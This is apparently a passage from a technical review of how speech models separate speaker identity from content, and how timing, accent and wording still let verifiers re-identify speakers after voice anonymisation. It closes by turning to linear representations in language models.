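The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. For each such set z, infinitely many invertible maps f give f(z) the same distribution as z but make every number in f(z) depend on every number in z. The factors needn't be normally distributed. Rotating points spread uniformly over a square changes their distribution, but stretching each coordinate to a normal distribution, rotating, and then undoing the stretch spreads the points uniformly over the square again.

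*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) makes a similar point about autoencoders, which compress an input into a code and reconstruct the input from it. If an invertible map scrambles the code and the decoder unscrambles it before reconstructing the input, the reconstruction error stays the same, so low error doesn't favour a code that keeps factors apart.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to disentangle factors. The random seed and the settings affected how well the models separated the factors more than the choice of method did. The researchers found no way to identify the models that did this well without labels.

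The theorem does not rule out methods that use extra knowledge. In speech, for example, a method can use the fact that the speaker stays the same throughout a recording while the sounds change. Most of the methods below also rely on a speaker recogniser, transcripts, or an engineer's knowledge of how voices differ.

### A narrow bottleneck

*AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tries to remove the speaker's voice with a bottleneck, a layer too small to pass on the whole recording. A content encoder turns a recording into a short code. A second network, already trained to recognise speakers, summarises the person's voice in 256 numbers. A decoder learns to reproduce the recording from the code and the summary. To change the voice after training, the user gives the decoder a summary of another person's voice.

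The method depends on the decoder getting the voice from the summary. Suppose it takes 100 units of information to describe a recording, 30 for the voice and 70 for everything else.

- With room for 100 units, the code can copy the recording. Reconstruction is perfect, and the whole voice leaks.
- With room for 80, the code must lose 20 units. Losing words would make the reconstruction worse, but losing voice costs nothing because the decoder has the summary. The remaining 10 units of voice can stay, since nothing penalises them.
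- With room for 70, the words fit and the voice doesn't.
- With room for 50, the code loses 20 units of words as well, and the decoder can't restore them.

The ideal bottleneck is therefore the narrowest one that still allows perfect reconstruction. Qian and colleagues compared three widths by training a classifier to recognise 40 speakers from the code. The encoder's input spectrogram has 5,000 numbers per second.

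| Bottleneck | Numbers per second | Reconstruction error | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| AutoVC | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

The middle width is a good compromise, but it isn't the ideal point. Its reconstruction error is more than twice that of the wide bottleneck, and the classifier still identifies the speaker nearly five times as often as chance (2.5%). Some of that accuracy may come from memorisation, because Qian and colleagues measured it on the training set.

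They also prove that a suitable bottleneck allows ideal conversion as recordings get longer. In one step, they show that the code's information about the speaker, divided by the number of frames, approaches 0. But this is true of any code, even one that identifies the speaker exactly, because singling out one person among 8 billion takes 33 bits however long the recording is.

### Discrete and soft units

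Another way to limit the code is to round it off. K-means sorts HuBERT's frame vectors into, say, 100 clusters, and the system keeps only each frame's cluster number, so each frame carries at most 6.6 bits instead of 768 numbers. If the clusters match speech sounds, rounding should remove information about the speaker's voice.

Converting speech into discrete units also damages some words. Van Niekerk, Carbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Discrete and Soft Speech Units for Improved Voice Conversion*, give the example of "fin". An unclear frame of the "f" may be assigned to a neighbouring cluster, and the synthesiser then produces "thin".

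They proposed soft units to fix this. They fine-tuned HuBERT to predict each frame's cluster and used the vector s from which it makes the prediction as the soft unit. The probability of cluster i is exp(sim(s, eᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(s, eₖ)/τ), where eᵢ is a learned vector for the cluster, sim is the cosine similarity and τ sets how sharply the probabilities differ. An unclear frame can then count as 55% "f" and 45% "th".

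Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the units by converting English recordings from many speakers into one fixed target voice.

| Input to the synthesiser | Word error rate | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT clusters | 5.4% | 49.8% |
| HuBERT soft units | 2.6% | 45.6% |
| Raw HuBERT vectors | 2.8% | 27.8% |
| No conversion | 2.0% | – |

As in the LinearVC experiments, the verifier compares converted speech with real recordings of the target, so an EER of 50% means complete success. Soft units restore the words and, by this measure, keep only a little of the original voice. On the same recordings, the published AutoVC model had a word error rate of 73.3%, possibly because a bottleneck tuned on one corpus doesn't suit another.

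But this test is easy to pass. The synthesiser has learned to produce only one voice, so it tends to produce that voice whatever its input contains. Even raw HuBERT vectors, from which the speaker is easy to recognise, reach 27.8%.

The argument for soft units also has a gap. Van Niekerk and colleagues reason that the clusters contain almost no information about the voice, so a network that predicts them accurately has to learn a speaker-independent vector. But the network only has to learn a vector from which the cluster can be predicted. For example, the predictions use cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the vector s could be twice as long for Anna as for Ben without changing any of them.

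### Disguising the voice during training

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ContentVec*, changed HuBERT's training in three places to discourage it from encoding the speaker.

1. **The targets.** HuBERT's target clusters can reflect the voice. Qian and colleagues first converted all 960 hours of training speech to a single voice, then computed the clusters from the converted speech.
2. **The input.** They made two altered copies of each recording by multiplying the pitch by one random factor and the resonances of the vocal tract by another, each between about 0.7 and 1.4. The ratios between resonances, which distinguish vowels, stay the same. An extra loss rewards the network for giving similar vectors to the same moment in both copies, compared with other moments.
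3. **The predictor.** Voice conversion is imperfect, so some of the voice remains in the targets. The layers that make the final prediction therefore receive a summary of the speaker, as AutoVC's decoder does, and the content vectors don't have to supply it.

To check that the gains didn't come from a second round of training, the researchers retrained HuBERT without these changes. Compared with this control, ContentVec reduced speaker identification accuracy by as much as 36%. The across-speaker ABX error fell from 7.20% to 6.32%, and the word error rate of a recogniser trained on the vectors fell from 6.5% to 5.7%. Leaving out any one of the three changes raised the ABX error to between 6.9% and 7.1%.

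However, much of the voice remains. Hwang and Lee (2024) compared ContentVec with a much smaller network in *Removing Speaker Information from Speech Representation Using Variable-Length Soft Pooling*. They trained the small network on recordings whose pitch and speed they changed at random. It merges neighbouring frames into longer units, so that a slow version of a sentence lines up with a fast one.

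| Model | Speaker accuracy | ABX error |
|---|---|---|
| ContentVec | 37.7% | 5.13% |
| Small CPC model | 26.3% | 8.19% |
| Small model, CPC loss and matching loss | 17.7% | 7.61% |
| Small model, matching loss only | 5.2% | 13.8% |

The matching loss rewards similar vectors for the original and the altered recording. Used alone, it removes the most speaker information but also makes phones much harder to distinguish. Adding the CPC loss makes phones easier to distinguish again but also restores some speaker information. Even the plain CPC model, whose loss doesn't penalise speaker information, has a lower speaker accuracy than ContentVec. The CPC model has only 128 numbers per frame, while ContentVec has 768.

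### Transcripts and adversaries

A network needs little information about the speaker's voice to transcribe speech, so training it to transcribe might remove that information. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, found that it removes much of it. A speaker verifier's EER was 5.7% on the spectral features fed into their speech recogniser and 23.1% on the output of its encoder. Champion (2023), in *Anonymizing Speech*, found that a different recogniser removed much less, with the EER rising only from 3.7% to 6.7%. Ok, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, found speaker identity mainly in the intermediate encoder layers of recognisers built on self-supervised models.

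Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the remaining speaker information with adversarial training. They trained a second network, the adversary, to identify the speaker from the encoder's output. They trained the encoder to minimise L(words) − α·L(speaker), where L(words) is the recogniser's loss and L(speaker) is the adversary's. The encoder's loss therefore falls when the adversary gets worse at identifying the speaker, and α sets the weight of this effect.

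| Features | Accuracy on 251 training speakers | EER on 29 new speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, α = 0 | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Encoder, α = 0.5 | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Encoder, α = 2 | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

After adversarial training, the adversary could barely identify speakers from the encoder's output. But a verifier that Srivastava and colleagues trained separately recognised new speakers slightly better than it did before the adversarial training. The encoder may have learned to hide only the differences among the 251 training speakers, much as a subspace estimated from 40 speakers misses the differences among 40 others. The verifier also had a different design and far more training data than the adversary, so this experiment can't show whether the verifier did better because of the new speakers, its design or its data.

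Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ruled out both explanations in a similar experiment on tweets. Their network predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative while an adversary tried to guess the author's race, which the data set infers from location and dialect. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, which is chance. A new classifier with the adversary's design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once each removed more of the information about race, but none removed all of it.

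An encoder can make an adversary fail without removing any speaker information. Suppose one number in the encoder's output is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and the adversary has learned that positive means Anna. The encoder can make the adversary wrong every time by swapping the signs. Once the adversary has learned the new signs, the encoder can swap them back. Averaged over training, the adversary is right half the time, but a new classifier trained on the finished encoder's output is always right.

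Champion gave the method a better chance by training the adversary on 1,417 speakers and pausing the encoder's training to let the adversary catch up. The adversary's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 4.2%. Champion then synthesised speech in a new voice from the recogniser's features and trained a verifier on such speech. The verifier's equal error rate was 7.8% on LibriSpeech and 11.8% on VCTK with adversarial training, and 8.7% and 10.8% without it, so the adversary made no clear difference. The synthesiser also received the pitch of the original recording, which may account for part of the leak.

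### Speech generated from content alone

Torres and colleagues compared most of these approaches in one experiment. For each representation, they trained a separate generator to reconstruct speech from that representation alone. The generator has to use the voice in the representation or make one up. A description of a target voice could lead it to ignore leaked speaker information, so none is provided. If the output sounds like the original speaker, the representation must have contained information about that speaker.

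All the generators have the same design, with about 67 million parameters, and were trained on the same audiobook recordings. A verifier then compares each generated recording with real recordings of the original speaker and of other people, so a low equal error rate (EER) means the generated speech keeps the original speaker's voice. Torres and colleagues also train a probe to recognise the original speaker's gender from the generated speech. A probe that always answered "female" would be right 52.9% of the time.

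To measure how much of the wording is lost, they compare a recogniser's transcripts of the original and the generated speech. They use only original recordings that the recogniser transcribes correctly, so the loss could be greater for difficult speech.

| Representation | Size per frame | EER | Gender accuracy | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HuBERT vectors | 768 numbers | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
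| Soft units | 256 numbers | 2.2% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Text-supervised vectors | 256 numbers | 8.6% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| Reconstruction-only codes | 1 of 256 codes | 15.7% | 99.2% | 1.1% |
| ContentVec | 768 numbers | 16.3% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| HuBERT clusters | 1 of 256 codes | 36.1% | 78.4% | 2.3% |
| Phone posteriors | 40 numbers | 40.0% | 74.9% | 2.0% |
| Text-supervised codes | 1 of 256 codes | 46.6% | 53.0% | 2.7% |

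Phone posteriors are the probabilities that a phone recogniser assigns to 39 phones and silence. Torres and colleagues made the text-supervised codes by training a network to transcribe speech through a layer that replaces each vector with the nearest of 256 learned vectors. The text-supervised vectors come from the same network, just before that layer.

Soft units preserve the voice almost as well as raw HuBERT vectors. They seemed to remove most of it in van Niekerk and colleagues' test because the synthesiser used there could produce only one voice. Torres and colleagues used 64 clusters instead of 100 and a lighter form of fine-tuning, so they didn't repeat the original recipe exactly.

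Only the text-supervised codes hide gender as well as identity. The average pitch of speech generated from them typically differs from the original by 452 cents, or about four and a half semitones, compared with 48 cents for raw HuBERT vectors, so the voice evidently comes from the generator rather than the codes. However, 2.7% of the words change, about five times as many as with raw vectors. Torres and colleagues listened to the errors and traced most of them to frames in fast or unusual speech that the encoder had assigned to the wrong sound, as in van Niekerk and colleagues' example of "fin" and "thin".

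### Capacity and objective

Two controls show why the text-supervised codes work. The first uses reconstruction-only codes, which also allow 256 possibilities per frame but come from a network trained to rebuild HuBERT's vectors instead of transcribing. With these codes, the EER falls from 46.6% to 15.7% and gender is almost always recognisable, so a tight bottleneck is not enough to remove speaker information.

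This is consistent with AutoVC, which also learns by reconstruction. AutoVC's decoder receives the voice separately, so including it in the code doesn't improve the reconstruction. In the control, the decoder can get the voice only from the code, so losing it makes the reconstruction worse.

A bottleneck can't exclude a speaker's identity by size alone. With 256 codes at 50 frames per second, ten seconds of speech can carry 4,000 bits, and identifying one person among 8 billion takes only 33, less than 1% of that capacity. Whether the network encodes the voice depends more on whether doing so lowers its training loss.

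The second control keeps transcription as the task and changes the size of the vectors. The text-supervised vectors have 256 numbers per frame and an EER of only 8.6%. When Torres and colleagues cut them to 8 numbers, the EER rose to 39.7%, gender accuracy fell from 99.0% to 71.9%, and the share of changed words rose from 0.7% to 2.4%. So transcription training isn't enough to remove the voice either when the vectors are large. The task doesn't penalise leftover voice information, and 256 numbers can hold both voice and words.

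Limiting the code's capacity makes the network discard some information, and the training task determines which information it discards. Rounding to discrete codes seems to help mainly by limiting capacity, since using 8 unrounded numbers has a similar effect. The number of codes matters less than the training task. Reducing it from 1,024 to 64 raises the EER from 12.8% to 20.3% for reconstruction and from 46.3% to 48.4% for transcription, so the EER remains much higher for transcription at either size.

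Champion found that the same combination also worked in a complete anonymisation system, tested with a verifier trained on anonymised speech. Restricting the recogniser's features to 64 codes raised the EER on LibriSpeech from 8.7% to 21.1%, but it raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 12.4%. Training the recogniser on 600 hours of speech instead of 100 cut the word error rate to 6.7%, while the EER fell only to 20.0%. Much of the increase in word errors therefore came from a weak recogniser and could be reversed with little loss of anonymity.

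### Why these figures are lower bounds

Torres and colleagues call their results lower bounds on the information in each representation. The generator may not use voice information that is present, and the verifier may not recognise a voice that the generator has reproduced.

Training generators with three times as many parameters changed the equal error rate from 36.1% to 34.8% for HuBERT clusters and from 46.6% to 47.7% for text-supervised codes. Neither change was statistically significant, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on the size of the generator. But the larger generators were still trained to produce plausible speech rather than to recognise speakers.

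Training a verifier directly on the codes is a stronger test. Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, did this with HuBERT clusters because a synthesiser can add details that the clusters don't contain. With 1,024 clusters, the EER was 18.8% for layer 4 and 21.5% for layer 9. Torres and colleagues report 32.4% for 1,024 clusters of layer 6. The recordings differ, but Yeh and Tang's seem to be harder, since raw HuBERT vectors gave them EERs of 4.4% and 6.5%. A verifier trained directly on the text-supervised codes might likewise get an EER below 46.6%.

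### Separating the voice or discarding it

The text-supervised codes come closest to containing no trace of the voice because they discard it. Their success therefore doesn't show that a network can retain both speaker and content while keeping them separate, which is what researchers want to know about HuBERT or a language model.

Someone must also decide in advance what to discard. *Representation Learning* notes that this is often hard, especially when several tasks will use the same features, and recommends disentangling as many factors as possible while losing as little information as is practical. ContentVec's training, for example, also made regional accents harder to recognise, although an accent depends partly on which sounds a person uses.

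Most of the experiments above test only whether the content part reveals the speaker. A system that separates the two must also keep the words out of the speaker part. Yeh and Tang ran both tests on k-means clusters, which some earlier researchers had said disentangle speaker from content. They subtracted each frame's cluster centre from its vector and examined the remainder, which should contain the voice without the phones if the clusters do separate them.

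| HuBERT layer 9 | Phone error rate | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Cluster centre | 23.4% | 21.5% |
| Remainder | 8.3% | 7.3% |

Phones can be identified from the remainder almost as well as from the whole vector, and far better than from the cluster centre. The remainder and the centre each contain both speaker and phone information. Rounding made both kinds of information harder to read from the centres but did not separate them.

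## Speaker identity carried by timing, accent and wording

A content vector containing only a perfect transcript could still reveal who was speaking. People differ in the words they choose, the sounds they use for those words and how long they hold each sound. Training can't remove these clues without changing the content, so how well a model can separate speaker from content depends partly on how independent the two are in real speech. Liu and colleagues assumed independence when they predicted orthogonal subspaces, and Locatello and colleagues' theorem also concerns independent factors.

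### When content identifies the speaker

Two factors are statistically independent if learning one never changes the probabilities of the other. For speaker S and content C, this means P(S, C) = P(S) × P(C) for every combination of the two.

An accent alone can break this condition. Suppose Anna and Ben speak equally often. Anna comes from the south of England and says "bath" with a long "ah" nine times in ten, while Ben comes from the north and does so one time in ten. If a phone transcript shows "ah" in this word, the speaker is nine times as likely to be Anna as Ben. If three such words all have "ah", and each speaker's choice of vowel in one word is independent of the others, the odds that the speaker is Anna are 9³, or 729 to 1. The transcript contains no pitch or other acoustic information, and every phone in it is correct.

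Mutual information, written I(S; C), measures how many bits C reveals about S on average, and is 0 only if the two are independent. Telling two people apart takes 1 bit, and one "bath" vowel supplies 0.53 of it. For any vector Z from which the content can be recovered exactly,

I(S; Z) = I(S; C) + I(S; Z | C).

The term I(S; C) is the information about the speaker in the content itself, so every vector that preserves the content includes it. The term I(S; Z | C) is the information about the speaker that the vector adds once the content is known. If Z also recorded a pitch that always distinguished Anna from Ben, it would contain the full 1 bit, of which 0.47 would come from this second term. Deleting the pitch would reduce the total to 0.53 bits, and it could not be lowered further without changing the phones.

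The split between speaker and content depends on what counts as content. If content is the sequence of words instead of phones, a model can store "bath" without storing which vowel the speaker used, so it can leave out the accent. The privacy guarantee of DP-VOXLET assumes that nobody can identify speakers from the content vectors, so it can't hold exactly for vectors that preserve an accent.

The dependence between speaker and content also grows over time. A single phone carries little information about the speaker, since most people use the same phones in similar proportions, but three vowels were enough to give odds of 729 to 1. Speaker and phone can therefore be nearly independent in single frames, which the orthogonality studies examined, even if a minute of the same speech identifies the speaker.

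### Phone durations

In *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification* (2024), Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi described each LibriSpeech reader by the average duration of each phone. To compare two sets of recordings, they divided the shorter average by the longer one for each phone, then averaged these ratios. An "s" that averages 80 milliseconds in one set and 100 in the other gives a ratio of 0.8.

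This comparison gave an equal error rate (EER) of about 39% with one utterance in each set and 2.5% with 60. Much of the information is in the pattern of durations rather than overall pace. With 60 utterances, speech rate alone gave an EER of 11.8%, while the phone averages still gave 3.8% after the researchers rescaled all the speech to the same rate.

In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025), the same three researchers then trained a neural verifier on whole sequences of phones. For each phone, the verifier receives a list of 336 numbers, one for every combination of phone, stress and position in the word. All are 0 except the one for the current phone, which gives its duration in frames. The verifier receives no pitch, loudness or other property of the sound.

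| Speech | What the verifier receives | 1 utterance | 4 utterances | 8 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | average phone durations | 41.9% | 32.2% | 26.0% |
| Original | phone labels and durations | 24.2% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Anonymised | phone labels and durations | 30.0% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| Anonymised | full spectrum | 22.9% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

The anonymiser in this experiment, called B3 in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, changes the voice, pitch and loudness but keeps the original durations. The phone verifier had not trained on anonymised speech, yet it does nearly as well on B3's output as a verifier that had and that also has access to the full spectrum. Tomashenko and colleagues used exact transcripts to locate the phones. An attacker would normally have to rely on a speech recogniser, whose errors might weaken the attack.

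The text-supervised codes that hid the speaker best in Torres and colleagues' comparison still come at a fixed rate per second, so they preserve much of the original timing. A verifier trained on phone labels and durations, with several utterances per speaker, might recognise speakers much better than the general verifier they used.

### Different readers, different books

The 2025 verifier receives the sequence of phones as well as their durations, so it can also learn what each person tends to say. This is a serious problem in LibriSpeech, because different readers usually read different books.

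In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to recognise readers solely from transcripts of the books they read aloud, using data from the VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge. On the development set, the EER averaged 33.7% for women and 36.3% for men. For one reader it was only 1.6%, and the words that identified this reader included "church", "Vatican" and "heretics". Another reader was recognisable from "meat", "salad" and "casserole". Both had already stood out because three anonymisers with very different designs had failed to hide them from an audio verifier.

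In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026), Franzreb, Das and colleagues separated the phones from their durations. They also tested speech that a recogniser had transcribed and a synthesiser had read out in a new voice, leaving only the recognised words from the original. For comparison, they used EdAcc, a corpus of spontaneous conversations between people with many accents.

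| What the verifier receives | LibriSpeech, original | LibriSpeech, resynthesised | EdAcc, original | EdAcc, resynthesised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full spectrum | 0.4% | 34.8% | 6.5% | 45.9% |
| Phones and durations | 23.7% | 34.5% | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| Phones only | 30.4% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.5% |

On original LibriSpeech recordings, the phones alone lower the EER from 50% to 30.4%, and adding their durations lowers it by only another 6.7 points, so most of this verifier's success comes from the text. On EdAcc, phones and durations are both much less useful for identifying speakers. Part of that difference may come from the training data, since all the verifiers in the table learned from LibriSpeech and may have missed cues that matter in conversation. When Franzreb and colleagues added EdAcc recordings to the training data, the full-spectrum EER on resynthesised EdAcc speech fell from 45.9%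 to 43.3%.

The resynthesised speech contains no trace of the original voice, yet its EER on LibriSpeech is only 34.8%. An anonymiser that keeps the words but scores close to 50% on the same dataset was probably tested against an attacker that didn't use the words. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the standard VoicePrivacy attacker doesn't exploit similarities in spoken content.

Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, take the opposite view of audiobooks and leave wording out of their evaluation. They reason that the words reflect the author's preferences more than the reader's. This is right about readers in general, since the wording would change if someone read a different book. Within LibriSpeech, however, few readers share a book, so the author's words identify the reader. Speaker and content are therefore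 dependent in this data set, but we can learn little about speech from that dependence.

The same problem explains only part of the results for average durations. In their 2024 study, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi resynthesised the speech from transcripts, so the new durations could no longer reflect the reader's habits. With 60 utterances, the EER was still 26.3%, which they suspect is due to the content of the books. A phone's length depends on the sounds and words around it, so a book's vocabulary can shift the averages. But the original durations from the same readers gave an EER of 2.5%, far lower than the text can account for.

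*Private kNN-VC* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence by changing the timing but not the words. The original voice converter replaces each WavLM vector with the average of its four nearest neighbours among the target speaker's vectors. Replacing the original phone durations with predicted ones raised the EER from 10.4% to about 22.5%. The books stayed the same, so they can't explain the rise, but dropping and repeating frames to change the durations may have removed other cues.

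The absolute EERs are less reliable. One version of the system scored 49.6% when the target voice always had the source speaker's gender and 18.3% when it could be any of the 100 targets. With unrestricted targets, replacing the durations raised the EER from 18.3% to 29.4%, so timing made a similar difference.

Timing therefore carries speaker identity, but nobody can say how much it contributes to the 1.8% result from eight utterances. The neural verifier receives the phones in order, so it can learn far more about a book than it could from average durations. Tomashenko and colleagues tested the verifier only on LibriSpeech and did not run it without the durations.

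### Wording in conversation

People choose their own words in conversation, but the topic can still mislead a verifier, because two calls about football may seem to come from the same person. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith, 2023) reports that models built to identify who wrote a text also worked surprisingly well on some transcripts, but did markedly worse as topic was controlled more strictly.

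Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a strict version of this control in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio*, which drew on the Fisher corpus of telephone calls between strangers. They paired calls by the same speaker only when the topics differed, and calls by different speakers only when the topics matched, so a verifier that relied on topic would do worse than chance. They disguised the voice in one call of each pair by transcribing the speech and synthesising it again. An audio verifier then failed, but a verifier that used only the words still recognised speakers, and it improved as it received more utterances.

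*Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Fisher calls with a different anonymiser, which converts the voice directly. In the table, both recordings in each pair are anonymised, and the columns show how many utterances the verifier receives from each side.

| Verifier | 5 utterances | 10 utterances | 15 utterances |
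|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 39.6% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| Audio, trained on original speech | 43.8% | 40.3% | 37.6% |
| Audio, trained on anonymised speech | 18.7% | 14.7% | 13.7% |

The words identify speakers better than the audio does, but only if the audio verifier has never trained on anonymised speech. After that training, the best audio verifier reached 7.0% with 15 utterances. It may have learned to use timing and wording too, so its better result doesn't show that the voice itself remained recognisable after anonymisation. These trials did not control for topic, but Garg and colleagues report similar results with topic controlled.

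Language models are stronger attackers. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave them about 200 words from one podcast speaker and 20 utterances from the same or another speaker, and asked how likely it was that both came from the same person. The two best models, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, had equal error rates between 25% and 29% when the texts came from different episodes.

In a harder test, all the texts in a comparison came from the same episode. The EERs of the two language models rose to 34.5% and 32.2%, while most of the older methods, which compare numerical summaries of the texts, fell close to chance. The older methods had evidently relied on what the episode was about. The language models' remaining success may not come entirely from personal style, since a host and a guest talk differently because of their roles. Still, wording carries some information about the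 speaker even when the topic is the same.

Paraphrasing can hide the speaker information carried by wording. Aggazzotti and colleagues had language models rewrite the transcripts, replace personal details with invented ones and change the length of utterances. This brought the words-only verifier's performance close to chance. Rewriting up to 16 utterances together worked better than rewriting each one alone, perhaps because some habits show only across several utterances.

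This protection also changes the content, as the equation above requires. GPT-5's paraphrases shortened the average utterance from 9.4 to 5.6 tokens (words or parts of words). They scored 0.70 on one measure of similarity in meaning, where identical transcripts score 1 and small models that failed to follow the instructions scored about 0.5. The verifier had not been trained on paraphrased speech, and Aggazzotti and colleagues warn that one trained on it might do better.

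### Accent

An accent affects both which phones a person uses and how each one sounds, so it is partly content and partly voice. In *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a speaker's accent survives anonymisation. They ran an accent classifier on 1,300 English utterances from 130 speakers. There were ten speakers for each of 13 accents, so random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time.

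They also compared three speaker verifiers on LibriSpeech. The first relies mainly on timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. The second uses cues other than timbre, such as rhythm, intonation and accent, and the third uses the accent classifier's vectors. The EERs below are for pairs in which both recordings are anonymised.

| Anonymiser | Accent accuracy | Timbre EER | Non-timbral EER | Accent EER |
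|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | – | – | – |
| B3 (phone transcript and synthesis) | 9.8% | 45.7% | 34.7% | 44.1% |
| B4 (neural audio codec) | 27.9% | 49.5% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| B5 (codes from a speech recogniser) | 7.7% | 48.7% | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| T10-2 (codec that separates content, voice and emotion) | – | 35.9% | 22.1% | 38.6% |

B5, which comes from Champion's work on restricting a recogniser's features to a few codes, reduces accent accuracy to chance. B4 leaves it at 27.9%, more than three times chance. The classifier was trained only on original speech, so it may have missed traces of accent in B5's output.

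After B5, the classifier still labels 56% of Canadian utterances correctly, but none of the English, Scottish or Irish ones. Bakari and colleagues worry, because of the Canadian result, that the anonymisers protect some accents less than others. But the classifier could get that result even if no Canadian accent survived, if it labels most of B5's output Canadian. Their B4 results are better evidence of unequal protection, since accuracy stays at 62% for English accents and 41% for Scottish ones.

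B4 also seems to change accents consistently. When the researchers tried to match speakers by accent, comparing original with anonymised speech gave an EER of 48.5%, close to chance, while comparing two anonymised recordings gave 38.8%. Speakers who shared an accent before anonymisation therefore still resembled one another afterwards, even though they no longer sounded like the originals.

In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2025) converted more than a million recordings to randomly chosen voices while keeping their timing. They then trained WavLM to recognise the original speakers, so it had to rely on whatever the conversion had preserved. On speech from the anonymisation system T10-2, this non-timbral verifier had an equal error rate of 22.1%, far lower than the timbre verifier's 35.9%.

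The gap between the two verifiers is only a rough measure of these cues, because the non-timbral verifier has a different architecture and training corpus, and voice conversion may have left some timbre in the speech. Accent doesn't explain most of the gap, since the accent vectors do worse than timbre on T10-2. Rhythm and intonation are more likely sources. The test uses LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings, so the wording of the books may also contribute.

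Bakari and colleagues also modified B4 to give its synthesiser the letters of the transcript. Accent accuracy fell from 27.9% to 18.4%. Letters specify the word but not how the speaker pronounced it, so the synthesiser tends towards a standard pronunciation. But the new version also has a different synthesiser, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately.

### The same text with the same timing

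A verifier may recognise a speaker from content vectors for three reasons. The model may have kept some of the voice, which better training could remove without losing content. The speakers may differ in timing, accent or wording, and any accurate record of the speech would keep those differences. Or the recordings may have each person saying different things, which a better corpus would correct.

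An experiment could distinguish them by removing the differences in content and timing one at a time:

1. Have every speaker read the same sentences. Use one half of the sentences as the known recordings and the other half as the recordings to identify. A verifier that receives only the words should then have an EER of 50%.
2. Choose speakers with the same accent, and keep only the readings in which they all use the same phones.
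3. Stretch or shorten each phone so that it has the same duration in every reading. A verifier that receives phone labels and durations should now also be at 50%, which confirms that the matching worked.
4. Pass the matched recordings through the speech model and train a new verifier on its content vectors. Test it on speakers whom it has not heard before.

If the verifier still recognises speakers as well as before the matching, the model has kept some information about the voice. If its EER rises to nearly 50%, most of the original leakage came from wording, accent or timing. Measuring the EER after each matching step would show roughly how much each contributed.

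A second experiment could instead use one synthetic voice to speak each person's own words with that person's phones and durations. Since the voice is always the same, a verifier could tell people apart only by differences in content and timing. The resynthesised LibriSpeech and EdAcc recordings already do this for wording alone.

VCTK provides some of the shared sentences, but its 109 speakers are few for training a verifier. The LibriSpeech set that VoicePrivacy uses has 921. Changing the durations could also create new clues, because a slow reader's speech needs more shortening than a fast reader's, and the resulting distortion might identify the reader. Intonation and loudness would still differ, so the researchers would have to decide whether to count them as content, as they must for a system that has to preserve emotion.

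## Linear directions and sparse features in language models

Speaker and phone are only two concepts, and corpora label both of them. Researchers who study language models apply the linear representation hypothesis to thousands of concepts, most of which nobody has labelled, and they mean different things by it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and don't test it. From weak to strong, the main claims are:

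1. **Reading:** a linear probe can read some concepts from the network's vectors.
2. **Steering:** adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the vectors changes the network's behaviour as expected.
3. **Orthogonality:** unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions.
4. **Completeness:** every feature that the network uses is such a direction.

The reading claim is hard to refute, because a failure with one concept, layer or model is little evidence about the others. A single counterexample is enough to refute the completeness claim. The steering claim needs its own evidence, since a network may not use information that a probe can read.

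A probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% in the fourth layer when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether a relation is represented linearly also depends on the training text. GPT-J and OLMo had linear representations of relations between words that often occur together in that text, such as country and capital, but not of relations between words that seldom do, such as company and chief executive.

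### The causal inner product

One widely cited formal version comes from Park and colleagues (2024). It starts from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the concept can be linear in three senses:

- **Subspace:** the differences within the pairs all lie in one shared subspace, in this case a line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
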